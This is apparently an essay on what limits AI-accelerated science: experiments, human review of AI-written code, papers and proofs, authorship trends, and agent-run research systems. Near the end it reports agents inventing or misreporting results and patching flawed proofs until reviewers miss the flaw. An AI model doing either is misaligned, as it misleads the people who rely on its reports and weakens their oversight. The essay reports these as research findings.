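These are scientists' impressions, and a company that sells AI collected them. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. Three-quarters of the scientists named something other than laboratories as the constraint. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, although he suspects many are worth considering.

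Nearly half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which seems to conflict with the shift towards neglected proteins after AlphaFold. AI users tend to work on topics with abundant data. But DeepMind ran AlphaFold on almost every known protein and released the results for free, which may explain why biologists shifted towards obscure proteins, since they could start with a predicted structure.

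### Scarce experiments or scarce understanding?

In mathematics, the shortage is almost entirely one of understanding. Sina cites the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that AI will produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, even if the proofs are correct. More laboratories would not solve that problem. By contrast, a chemist who knows exactly which ten molecules to test, and what each result would mean, may only be waiting for a machine to run the tests.

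Most cases are harder to classify. Gamble notes that in the physical sciences, checking an AI prediction often means doing the experiment, so the time scientists say they spend checking may reflect a lack of equipment as much as a lack of expertise. We can partly separate the two by imagining that a particular experiment were free. If tests of small molecules were free, drug researchers could find one that binds to each of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold has predicted, but they still wouldn't know which of those proteins cause disease. To find out, they would need different experiments, such as switching off a gene in an animal, and someone who could interpret the results. If making crystals were free, chemists could make all 381,000 that GNoME predicted, but they would still have to decide which properties to measure.

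In much of biology and chemistry, the shortage of experiments is probably the more immediate one, and automation will relieve it unevenly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Investors nevertheless gave Periodic Labs, a company co-founded by one of GNoME's leaders, $300 million in September 2025 to build physical laboratories, according to the blog post *AI accelerating scientific discovery*.

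In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that will let researchers specify remotely what they want a protein to do. AI will design the protein, and machines will make and test it. Sina reports that the project plans to study more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. The machines can feed every result back into the design model, but people who want to know why some proteins work will have far more results than they can study one by one.

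## Human review of code, papers and proofs written by AI

Programmers, journal editors and mathematicians can usually check a result without a laboratory. This makes it easier to tell whether AI output in their fields is piling up because too few people can check it.

### Code that ships with less human review

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests the average active developer wrote each month slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025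 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of this increase may have had nothing to do with AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods, which compared developers only with coworkers who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the gain to the passage of time. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

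The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Applying the percentages that He and colleagues report to every 100 pull requests before the target gives roughly these numbers:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
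| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many got no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after. Almost all the extra work each reviewer took on was approvals without comment, which may mean the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or hardly looked.

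Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. But people can only undo or fix faults they notice, and less review gives them fewer chances to notice. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain.

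The amount of human review varies widely elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without detectable AI, the same as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

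### Much more code, a few more releases

More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using records of when they used AI. The study matched AI users with similar developers and measured commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

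The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% rise in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

They explain this by people becoming the bottleneck, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and corresponds to a θ of −3 in Jones's formula for the rate of progress:

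θ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3

With θ at −3, making machines infinitely productive at half of the tasks would raise output by only 26%, instead of doubling it as in Jones's example:

(½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

The elasticity doesn't show which human work is scarce. It could be reviewing code, but someone also has to decide what to build, test it with customers and persuade people to use it. Releases are also an uneven measure, since developers may put more improvements into each one. The flat use of apps suggests that part of the constraint is outside software development, because people have limited time to spend on apps.

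The study by He and colleagues shows how review changed inside a company, but it covers only one, with generous access to AI, and it reports trends without estimating how much of the change AI caused. Demirer and colleagues' much larger sample is better evidence that gains in coding shrink before they reach users, but it doesn't show how much of the loss occurs in review.

### More papers for journal editors to reject

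Researchers have also used AI to write more papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews received since January 2021 by *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. The journal got 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier period includes a year in which authors could already use it.

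Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a program trained to detect AI writing. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. A desk rejection means an editor turned a paper down without sending it to reviewers.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejections | Invitations to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
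| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not hurt a paper's chances, but papers with heavy use did much worse. The last column exaggerates the difference. Of the 144 papers with the highest scores for AI use that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because many were recent and still under review. Among those with a decision, 15% were invited to revise, compared with 23% in the lowest group.

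When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on editors' decisions, so editors probably weren't reacting to AI writing itself. Heavy AI use may instead be more common among authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway.

The detector has limits as well. In an independent test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. But real papers often mix human and AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article and find better phrasing, then revised it heavily, and it scored only 8.8%. Pangram also can't detect AI help with data analysis or background reading. The researchers checked 230 full manuscripts and found that some with low-scoring abstracts had high scores in the body. They therefore sensibly report only overall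 trends rather than judge individual papers, but the lowest group in the table still contains an unknown number of AI users.

The increase extends beyond one journal. Gartenberg and colleagues cite research by Kusumegi and others, which found that authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints on three major servers than those who didn't. The data ended in June 2024. Authors who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

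Good prose was never much help to editors at *Organization Science* in spotting careless work, so they might lose little if AI can make any paper sound professional. An abstract one standard deviation easier to read was only about two percentage points less likely to be desk-rejected. AI-heavy abstracts were also harder to read on average, with longer words and more jargon, although they had less hedging and were more specific. Readability formulas count features such as word length, so they can't show whether fluent writing fooled anyone.

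The journal coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, almost all of them volunteers. Reviewers' average load stayed about the same, but some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Few recently published papers show much sign of AI writing, so the extra effort seems to be keeping out most of the weak submissions.

### What a computer can check in a proof

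On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

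Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. Readers then don't have to check the steps themselves, which could take an expert months for a long proof. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

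A reader still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one its author meant to prove. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. The fault is obvious in that theorem, but it would be harder to spot in one with ten technical conditions, two of which contradict each other. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, adds that people need to check which axioms a proof assumes and whether it takes shortcuts.

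Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, all with Lean proofs, and said they were on problems where there had been no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Small risks of error add up when a conclusion rests on many claims. If Lean has checked the proofs and people have checked the statements, a mathematician could combine the results with far less risk and without understanding the proofs.

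### What mathematicians found in the manuscripts

Errors soon turned up, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. According to Mint, OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, conditions and citations. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

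People may still need to check the written paper when a result has a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes with the written paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but someone who reads the paper to find out why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

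Some experts couldn't follow the manuscripts at all. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. But the quality varies, and Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

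One case gives a rough idea of how long it takes to understand a proof written by AI. In late September, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, found the first proof of a conjecture that interested the mathematician Constantin Kogler. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it as fast as they could. OpenAI then included a proof of the same conjecture in its October release, and Kogler posted his own paper four hours later. If each of the 372 families took two people ten days, the total would be 7,440 days of work, or about 34 years for one person working 220 days a year. Mathematicians could easily manage that if any of them could read any paper, but only a few specialists may be able to follow a given proof, and they have other work.

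### AI reviewers

AI could also do some of the reviewing. The software company has gone furthest, with AI tools now reviewing 84% of its pull requests. Its quality measures have stayed stable, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught. The code might have improved, or the human reviews that disappeared might have been finding few problems.

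At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews now contain some AI writing. In an observational study, Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, accounting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing paid more attention to theory and less to data, and reviews written almost entirely with AI covered a narrower range of concerns. Less attention to data would matter because authors often can't fix a flaw in the data by rewriting. But the study measured attention by counting words such as "theory" and "sample", and a review that mentions data only once can still identify a fatal flaw. AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected papers, perhaps because editors relied on the other reviews or on their own judgment.

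Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the mathematics. Its answer described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This warning could be correct or a false alarm, and she had no way to find out which without an expert.

A better test would give AI and human reviewers the same mix of sound papers and papers with known errors, then count missed errors and false alarms. OpenAI's repository keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts, so researchers could use the three with the sign error and the 14 revised ones. They would need a model that hadn't seen the corrections. They should also record which errors each reviewer misses, to see whether AI catches the ones that people don't.

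### If human checking were free

Free human review would probably raise the software company's output only a little, because the company already merges 85% of its pull requests. Careful review would mostly give it better code and shorter waits. Review isn't the main limit on output there because the company allows code to ship without it. If hidden defects later cause serious failures, managers may require more review, which could then become the main limit. For now, the age of the code may limit output more. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in the company's newer code repositories but by only about 12% in those from before 2022, an increase that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

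If checking papers took no effort, the editors of *Organization Science* would be greatly relieved, but weak papers would still be weak. The journal's problem comes partly from what universities reward. After ChatGPT's release, submissions with AI writing increased more at business schools that had responded strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts. Gartenberg and colleagues' measure of these incentives is noisy, but if they are right, universities could reduce the load on editors by rewarding fewer, better papers.

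In mathematics, human checking is already the bottleneck in turning these manuscripts into established knowledge. If checking took no effort, mathematicians would soon know which of the hundreds of results to keep. More computing power for the model would only produce more results to check. More Lean proofs would help, and OpenAI plans to add them, but people would still have to check the statements and work out what the proofs mean.

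OpenAI took a different approach when it announced three more results in late October. One would disprove a hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Hundreds of papers have relied on that hypothesis, and according to Inc. Russia, two of the three specialists coordinating the checking of the proof helped to formulate it in 1999. OpenAI published that proof with a Lean version. It held back a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists want to be convinced the proof is correct before they release it.

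## Whether AI lets one person cover more fields

Specialist reviewers would matter less if AI could make people competent outside their own field. Cheaper technology seems to have reduced the need for specialists at least once before. In 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that also made motion-sensing research much cheaper. The management researcher Florenta Teodoridis studied how the Kinect changed who worked with whom. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites her study as evidence that cheaper research technology can replace specialists on a team.

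The Kinect helped with only one part of a project. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, can help with reading, programming, statistics and writing, so they could change teams much more, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

One prediction is that AI will make it easier for one person to cover more fields, so people will need fewer collaborators. In Jones's model, researchers who each cover 0.4 of an area's underlying knowledge work in teams of three. If AI let each of them cover half, two would be enough.

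AI may instead lead people to specialize further, because it raises what they can produce within a specialty and makes it easier to hand the rest to someone else. For example, an LLM can explain one colleague's code to another. In Becker and Murphy's formula, with the values used earlier, cutting coordination costs by a third raises the best team size from four to nine. Each person then does less than half as many tasks as before.

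Agrawal and colleagues expect the effect to vary by task. They say AI opens a task to more people when it reduces the technical skill required, as in social science data analysis. It closes a task when it mostly helps people who already have rare expertise. In theoretical physics, for example, AI can explore possible solutions, but only an expert can tell which are any good.

Bianchini and Coroama add that the number of people who can do a task is different from the number a team needs. If a sociologist learns to run her own statistics with AI, more people can do that task, but her next paper may have one person working on the statistics instead of two. A fall in the number of people per task therefore doesn't show whether AI has let more people do the task or fewer.

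### Fewer solo papers disappearing

If AI reduces the need for collaborators, more researchers should publish alone. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, looked for this in OpenAlex, a public index of over 300 million works in 26 fields. The main results use its 126 million peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades. Matsui fitted one straight line to the share before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and another to the share afterwards, then compared their slopes:

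break in trend = slope after − slope before

In journals and conference series that published every year from 2018 to 2024, the share of solo-authored papers fell by 1.18 percentage points a year before the release and by 0.42 points a year afterwards. The positive break of about 0.75 points a year therefore reflects a slower decline, not a rise in solo authorship.

In the full sample the break was +1.72, so more than half of it seems to come from changes in which publications the index covered. The break was positive in 23 of the 26 fields, but solo authorship began to rise in only 11. Chemistry and physics were essentially flat, and the decline in the arts and humanities got slightly steeper. Across all fields, the solo share fell by 7.2 points between 2018 and 2022, including 2.9 points in 2022 alone, and then changed by less than a point in each of the next three years. The decline mostly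 stopped, so "return" overstates the change for science as a whole.

Matsui also followed individual authors, which helps rule out a change in who was publishing as the explanation. Before 2022, the chance that an active author would publish at least one solo paper in a given year was falling by about 0.9 percentage points a year. That decline also stopped or reversed, even after adjusting for authors' fields, experience, citations and output. The change was at least as large among authors who had for many years published only with others.

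### Why the timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause

ChatGPT became available to every field at once, so there is no comparison group of researchers without access. Most peer-reviewed papers published in early 2023 were also written before ChatGPT's release. When Matsui excluded November 2022 to June 2023, the estimated break was still +1.38, but the plausible range ran from just below zero to +2.79.

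Other things changed in the same period. OpenAlex lost one of its main data sources at the end of 2021 and overhauled how it identifies authors in July 2023. The wave of large-team papers about COVID-19 was also fading, which would raise the solo share even without AI. Matsui answers this last explanation fairly well. If solo authorship were only recovering from the pandemic, the fields where it had dropped most should have recovered most. But chemistry had one of the sharpest drops and didn't recover, while mathematics had no drop and one of the larger breaks.

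The differences between fields are better evidence of an AI effect than the date is. Coauthors in psychology and computer science often contribute writing, code or statistics, and both fields had breaks of about +1.7. Coauthors in chemistry are more likely to contribute laboratory work, which ChatGPT can't do. Engineering had the largest break, about +2.5, but fits this explanation less well. The chance that an individual engineer would publish alone barely changed, and the field's break fell to +0.65 when counting only publications that the index had covered throughout.

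The break was also largest among authors with five or fewer papers in their careers. Matsui suggests that AI has made it easier to finish a paper without help. It may also have helped paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale, to produce solo papers. Matsui couldn't separate the two effects and didn't assess the papers' quality.

### What people write when they write alone

People who use AI to cover more fields should produce more varied work. To test this, Matsui measured the average distance between papers by the same author, in the same kind of mathematical space that Hao and colleagues used. Solo papers published after 2022 were 23% closer together than coauthored papers from the same period.

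The 23% is a difference between solo and joint papers, not a change over time, so it can't show that AI made anyone narrower. Solo work may have been narrower long before ChatGPT, since coauthors bring their own interests. But the difference does count against the idea that solo authors are using AI to work across a wide range of fields.

Solo authors hadn't moved into new areas either. Matsui measured how far people's recent papers were from the centre of their joint work before 2022, and found almost no difference between solo papers and joint ones. People working alone were apparently doing part of what they had previously done with others.

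Matsui compared the subjects of solo papers before and after 2022, subtracting the shift in team papers over the same years. Solo papers had moved towards computational work, where LLMs help most, but only by 0.04 standard deviations. That would move a paper from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

### Who does what in a team

Most papers still have several authors, and the author list doesn't show how they divided the work. PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of science, asks authors to state who did what, using 14 standard roles. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six activities and examined 117,211 multi-author papers from 2018 to 2025.

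The table shows the average share of a paper's authors who took part in each of five activities. The last column adjusts for team size, field, international collaboration and the authors' experience.

| Activity | 2018–19 | 2024–25 | Adjusted change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and methods | 66.5% | 65.1% | −2.6 points |
| Data and coding | 39.9% | 42.6% | about 0 |
| Experiments and analysis | 67.7% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |
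| Writing | 77.8% | 79.2% | −2.7 points |
| Coordination | 39.4% | 39.2% | −1.4 points |

In a team of ten, the fall in writing means about one fewer writer for every four papers. The sixth activity, providing funding and resources, showed no clear break once Bianchini and Coroama left out an unusual year.

Individual roles also narrowed after 2022. By 2025 the average author took part in 0.08 fewer of the six activities, and coauthors' roles overlapped slightly less. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that colleagues no longer need to stay involved in each stage just to explain their part, because an LLM can help document an analysis or interpret someone else's code.

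But roles had been getting broader before 2022, and the later narrowing roughly cancelled this out. The unadjusted average was 3.22 activities per author in 2018–19 and 3.21 in 2024–25. The case for a large effect of AI therefore depends on assuming that the earlier broadening would have continued. Bianchini and Coroama projected that trend from only four years, 2018 to 2021, and the pandemic disrupted research in two of them.

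Almost all the change was in new teams, which made up 87% of the sample. A team counted as new if that exact set of authors had never published together, so its members might still have known each other for years. Teams that had already published together showed no clear departure from their earlier trends. Bianchini and Coroama think established teams keep to familiar routines because renegotiating who does what, and who gets credit, takes effort. If they are right, the full effect of AI on teams will take years to appear.

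The contribution statements could also miss some of AI's effect, because they record whether someone took part but not how much work that person did. A programmer who used to spend a month on the code and now spends a day is still listed in the same role.

The results by field don't closely match Matsui's. Business and decision sciences had some of the largest breaks in solo authorship, but neither showed a clear change in how PLOS ONE teams divided their work. Medicine changed on every measure. This may be partly because medicine supplied 43,792 papers and decision sciences only 932, so small changes are much easier to detect in medicine. Still, if LLMs were driving both trends, we'd expect them to appear in more of the same fields.

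AI may also give people more reasons to work together. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a field experiment inside an organization, proposes that AI frees time for collaboration and makes its users more valuable sources of knowledge. A researcher could need fewer colleagues for each task but consult more colleagues overall.

### Have researchers themselves become broader?

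Someone can have a narrow role on each paper but work on many subjects over several years. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* therefore reconstructed the publishing histories of researchers chosen at random from the author lists of papers in six fields. It scored, from 0 to 1, how far apart the topics of each person's earlier work were.

Researchers' breadth hardly changed between 2010–14 and 2019–22. The estimated change is a rise of 0.019, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.008 to a rise of 0.046. Individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics over roughly the same period, even though teams were growing.

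When the study measured breadth across everything each person had published in the previous five years, authors' breadth was 0.033 higher for papers from 2023 to 2025 than for those from 2010–14. When it used each person's last ten works instead, the rise was only 0.017 and no longer clearly different from zero. Some of the apparent broadening may therefore come from people publishing more papers, which gives them more chances to touch on different topics, rather than from AI helping them cover more fields.

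The study found no systematic break in its measures after 2022. Across the 83 subfields it compared, recent changes also had no clear relationship with a subfield's earlier use of AI. These results are weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because publication records will be slow to show any broadening. The five-year publishing history of someone who published in 2023, for example, is almost entirely from before ChatGPT.

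### An experiment with people outside their own field

Experiments can test what AI does more directly than publication records can. For *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied staff at a large British firm who attempted work that normally belonged to another occupation. They randomly chose who could use an AI tool built for the firm. In their experiment, AI closed the gap with the people who normally did the work more effectively for staff in related occupations than for those in distant ones, and more effectively for planning the work than for carrying it out.

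The firm was IG, an online trading company, and the task was to plan and write an article about investing for its website. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that the 78 participants were 12 web analysts, who normally write these articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. The table gives average grades out of five for participants who had AI.

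| Group | Planning the article | Writing the article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts planned significantly better articles than either of the other groups. When participants used AI, all three groups planned about equally well. The technology specialists still wrote worse articles, although they had enough help and used it readily. AI cut the average writing time across all participants from 87 minutes to 22.

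Interviews suggest that things went wrong because technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), whose second author worked on the experiment, reports that they cut the text until it was too short for search engines to rank well, and removed invitations to the reader to act because these seemed unnecessary. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The marketing specialists didn't normally write web articles either, but they knew what a good one should do.

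So the AI had supplied some of the missing expertise, but the technology specialists couldn't recognize it. It would be useful to know how the unedited drafts would have scored. If they would have matched the analysts' articles, the firm could have got better results by telling the technology specialists not to change the text. Leaving a draft unedited wouldn't be safe in research, where it can contain a serious error that only a specialist would notice.

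The experiment was small, and with only 12 web analysts, one or two unusually good or bad writers could have noticeably shifted the group's average. IG's head of research also provided the marking scheme, so the grades partly reflect how well people knew the company's preferences. Writing for a trading website is also very different from doing science. A scientist working in another field may face a wider gap than a developer writing marketing copy, and readers can't judge a proof or a toxicity estimate by whether it sounds right.

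Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and their co-authors found less of a barrier in another experiment, with professionals from research and commercial departments. Without AI, the researchers proposed more technical solutions and the commercial staff more commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed balanced solutions. This is consistent with the results on planning at IG, since proposing a solution is much closer to writing an outline than to finishing the product. A balanced proposal can still contain mistakes that neither department would catch.

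### Labour or expertise?

A collaborator can contribute expertise you lack or labour you could have done yourself with more time. So far, AI seems to have replaced more of the labour than the expertise. The solo authors in Matsui's study stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work, and PLOS ONE teams needed slightly fewer people for writing, which most of their members could already do. Neither study had data on who used AI, so this conclusion is tentative.

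Programming and statistics fall somewhere in between. For a psychologist who can't program, working code from an LLM supplies expertise they lack and may let them publish alone. These skills may be easier to get from AI than a field's subject knowledge because their results are partly checkable. A program that crashes is obviously wrong, and the psychologist may notice if an analysis gives an absurd answer. But code can also run without errors and test the wrong hypothesis. A statistician on the team might have caught that kind of mistake, so replacing a coauthor with AI also removes someone who would have read the paper and checked it.

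There is much less evidence that AI has given people the subject knowledge of a distant field. The experiment at IG suggests that AI can help outsiders plan work in such a field, which would help an integrator decide what to ask of each specialty. But it also suggests that outsiders have trouble judging the finished work, which an integrator has to do. IG ran the experiment in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Candelon and Bojinov themselves expect these limits to shift.

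Repeating the experiment with scientists and current models could show whether AI replaces labour, supplies expertise, or both. Researchers would each use AI to complete one project in their own field, one in a neighbouring field and one in a distant field, while others did the same projects without it. Specialists who didn't know who had used AI would grade the results, along with the AI's unedited drafts. AI would be replacing labour if it mainly saved time on projects in researchers' own fields, and supplying expertise if it brought their work in the distant field up to a specialist's standard. If the unedited drafts scored higher than the finished work, the researchers' changes would be making the work worse.

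## AI systems that do the combining, and what people add

Outsiders who use AI can plan work in a distant field but have trouble judging the result. One way around this is to let an AI system do the integration too. In such systems, a general language model usually divides a question into parts and gives each part to a separate agent. Some agents search different literatures, while others write code or run specialist software. Further agents check the results, and the general model compares them and writes a synthesis.

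### A mathematics project run by agents

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of this kind. It uses standard Gemini models without special training. A project coordinator talks to the user and sets up workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which creates agents to read papers, write programs or attempt proofs. The agents share files and send each other messages.

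Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In their version, the shape has to get around both left and right turns. The user wants to prove an upper bound, an area that no such shape can exceed. The session shows how the system works, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it solved the problem.

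| Stage | What the agents do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Point out which versions are still open and ask which to pursue | Chooses one, then edits and approves the goals |
| Reading | Find the methods behind earlier bounds and the exact statements of key results | Can follow progress or redirect the work |
| Building a method | Design a computer search, prove that it would give a valid bound, and write and test the code | Can follow progress or redirect the work |
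| Searching | Run the search and report that it is too slow | Suggests a way to rule out more shapes |
| Writing up | Draft a paper with margin notes on where claims came from, and have AI reviewers check it | Reads it and decides what to do next |

The person still chooses the question and makes the final decision, but the agents do most of the translation and much of the checking. The software also enforces some rules, such as preventing an agent from marking its code as finished until the code passes its tests and an AI reviewer accepts it. If a report fails its review, the user sees a warning that it may contain unresolved problems.

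In one test problem about tilings, the agents turned the question into a long list of true-or-false conditions and gave it to PySAT, a program that can only solve problems in that form. PySAT could solve the problem once a general model had recognized that it could be written that way. Gemini models working without the system tried to solve the same problem by theory alone, which was much harder.

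The research organization Epoch AI tested the system without human help on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. Better organization can therefore improve results a great deal without a more capable model, although some of the gain probably came from extra computing power, because the system could generate unlimited text. The result doesn't show that narrow components alone would be enough, because the agents that organized the work were general models.

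### A proof with a gap

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing some of its elements and the equations they satisfy. Lackenby wanted to know whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one equation would make the group infinite.

The system tried to prove and disprove this at the same time. A computer search found two descriptions with unnecessary equations, but that didn't settle the question, because the same groups might have other descriptions without any. While reviewing this work, an AI reviewer identified a way to prove that the answer was yes. The agents wrote up the proof, and a reviewer then found a flaw in it.

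Lackenby read the agents' rejected proof and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer agent's objection, he realized that he knew how to fill the gap. The system used his correction to write a complete proof, which he then made more general. Lackenby thinks the system works best for people who already know the area.

This is one success, reported by the system's developers, who say some other users found the system less effective. Nobody ran the system repeatedly without Lackenby to see whether it would eventually have filled the gap itself. Still, Zheng and colleagues consider current models far worse than people at deciding what to do when a project runs into unexpected difficulty. The agents sometimes revise a flawed argument until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw, which makes it hard for people to find too. At other times the agents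 and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents with much less human help. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

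Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but they gave no advice about the research. The researchers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They also checked each other's work with some success. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught all five. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

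The agents then gave up on those hypotheses after weak tests with small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings. When they failed, it concluded that no such method would help, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

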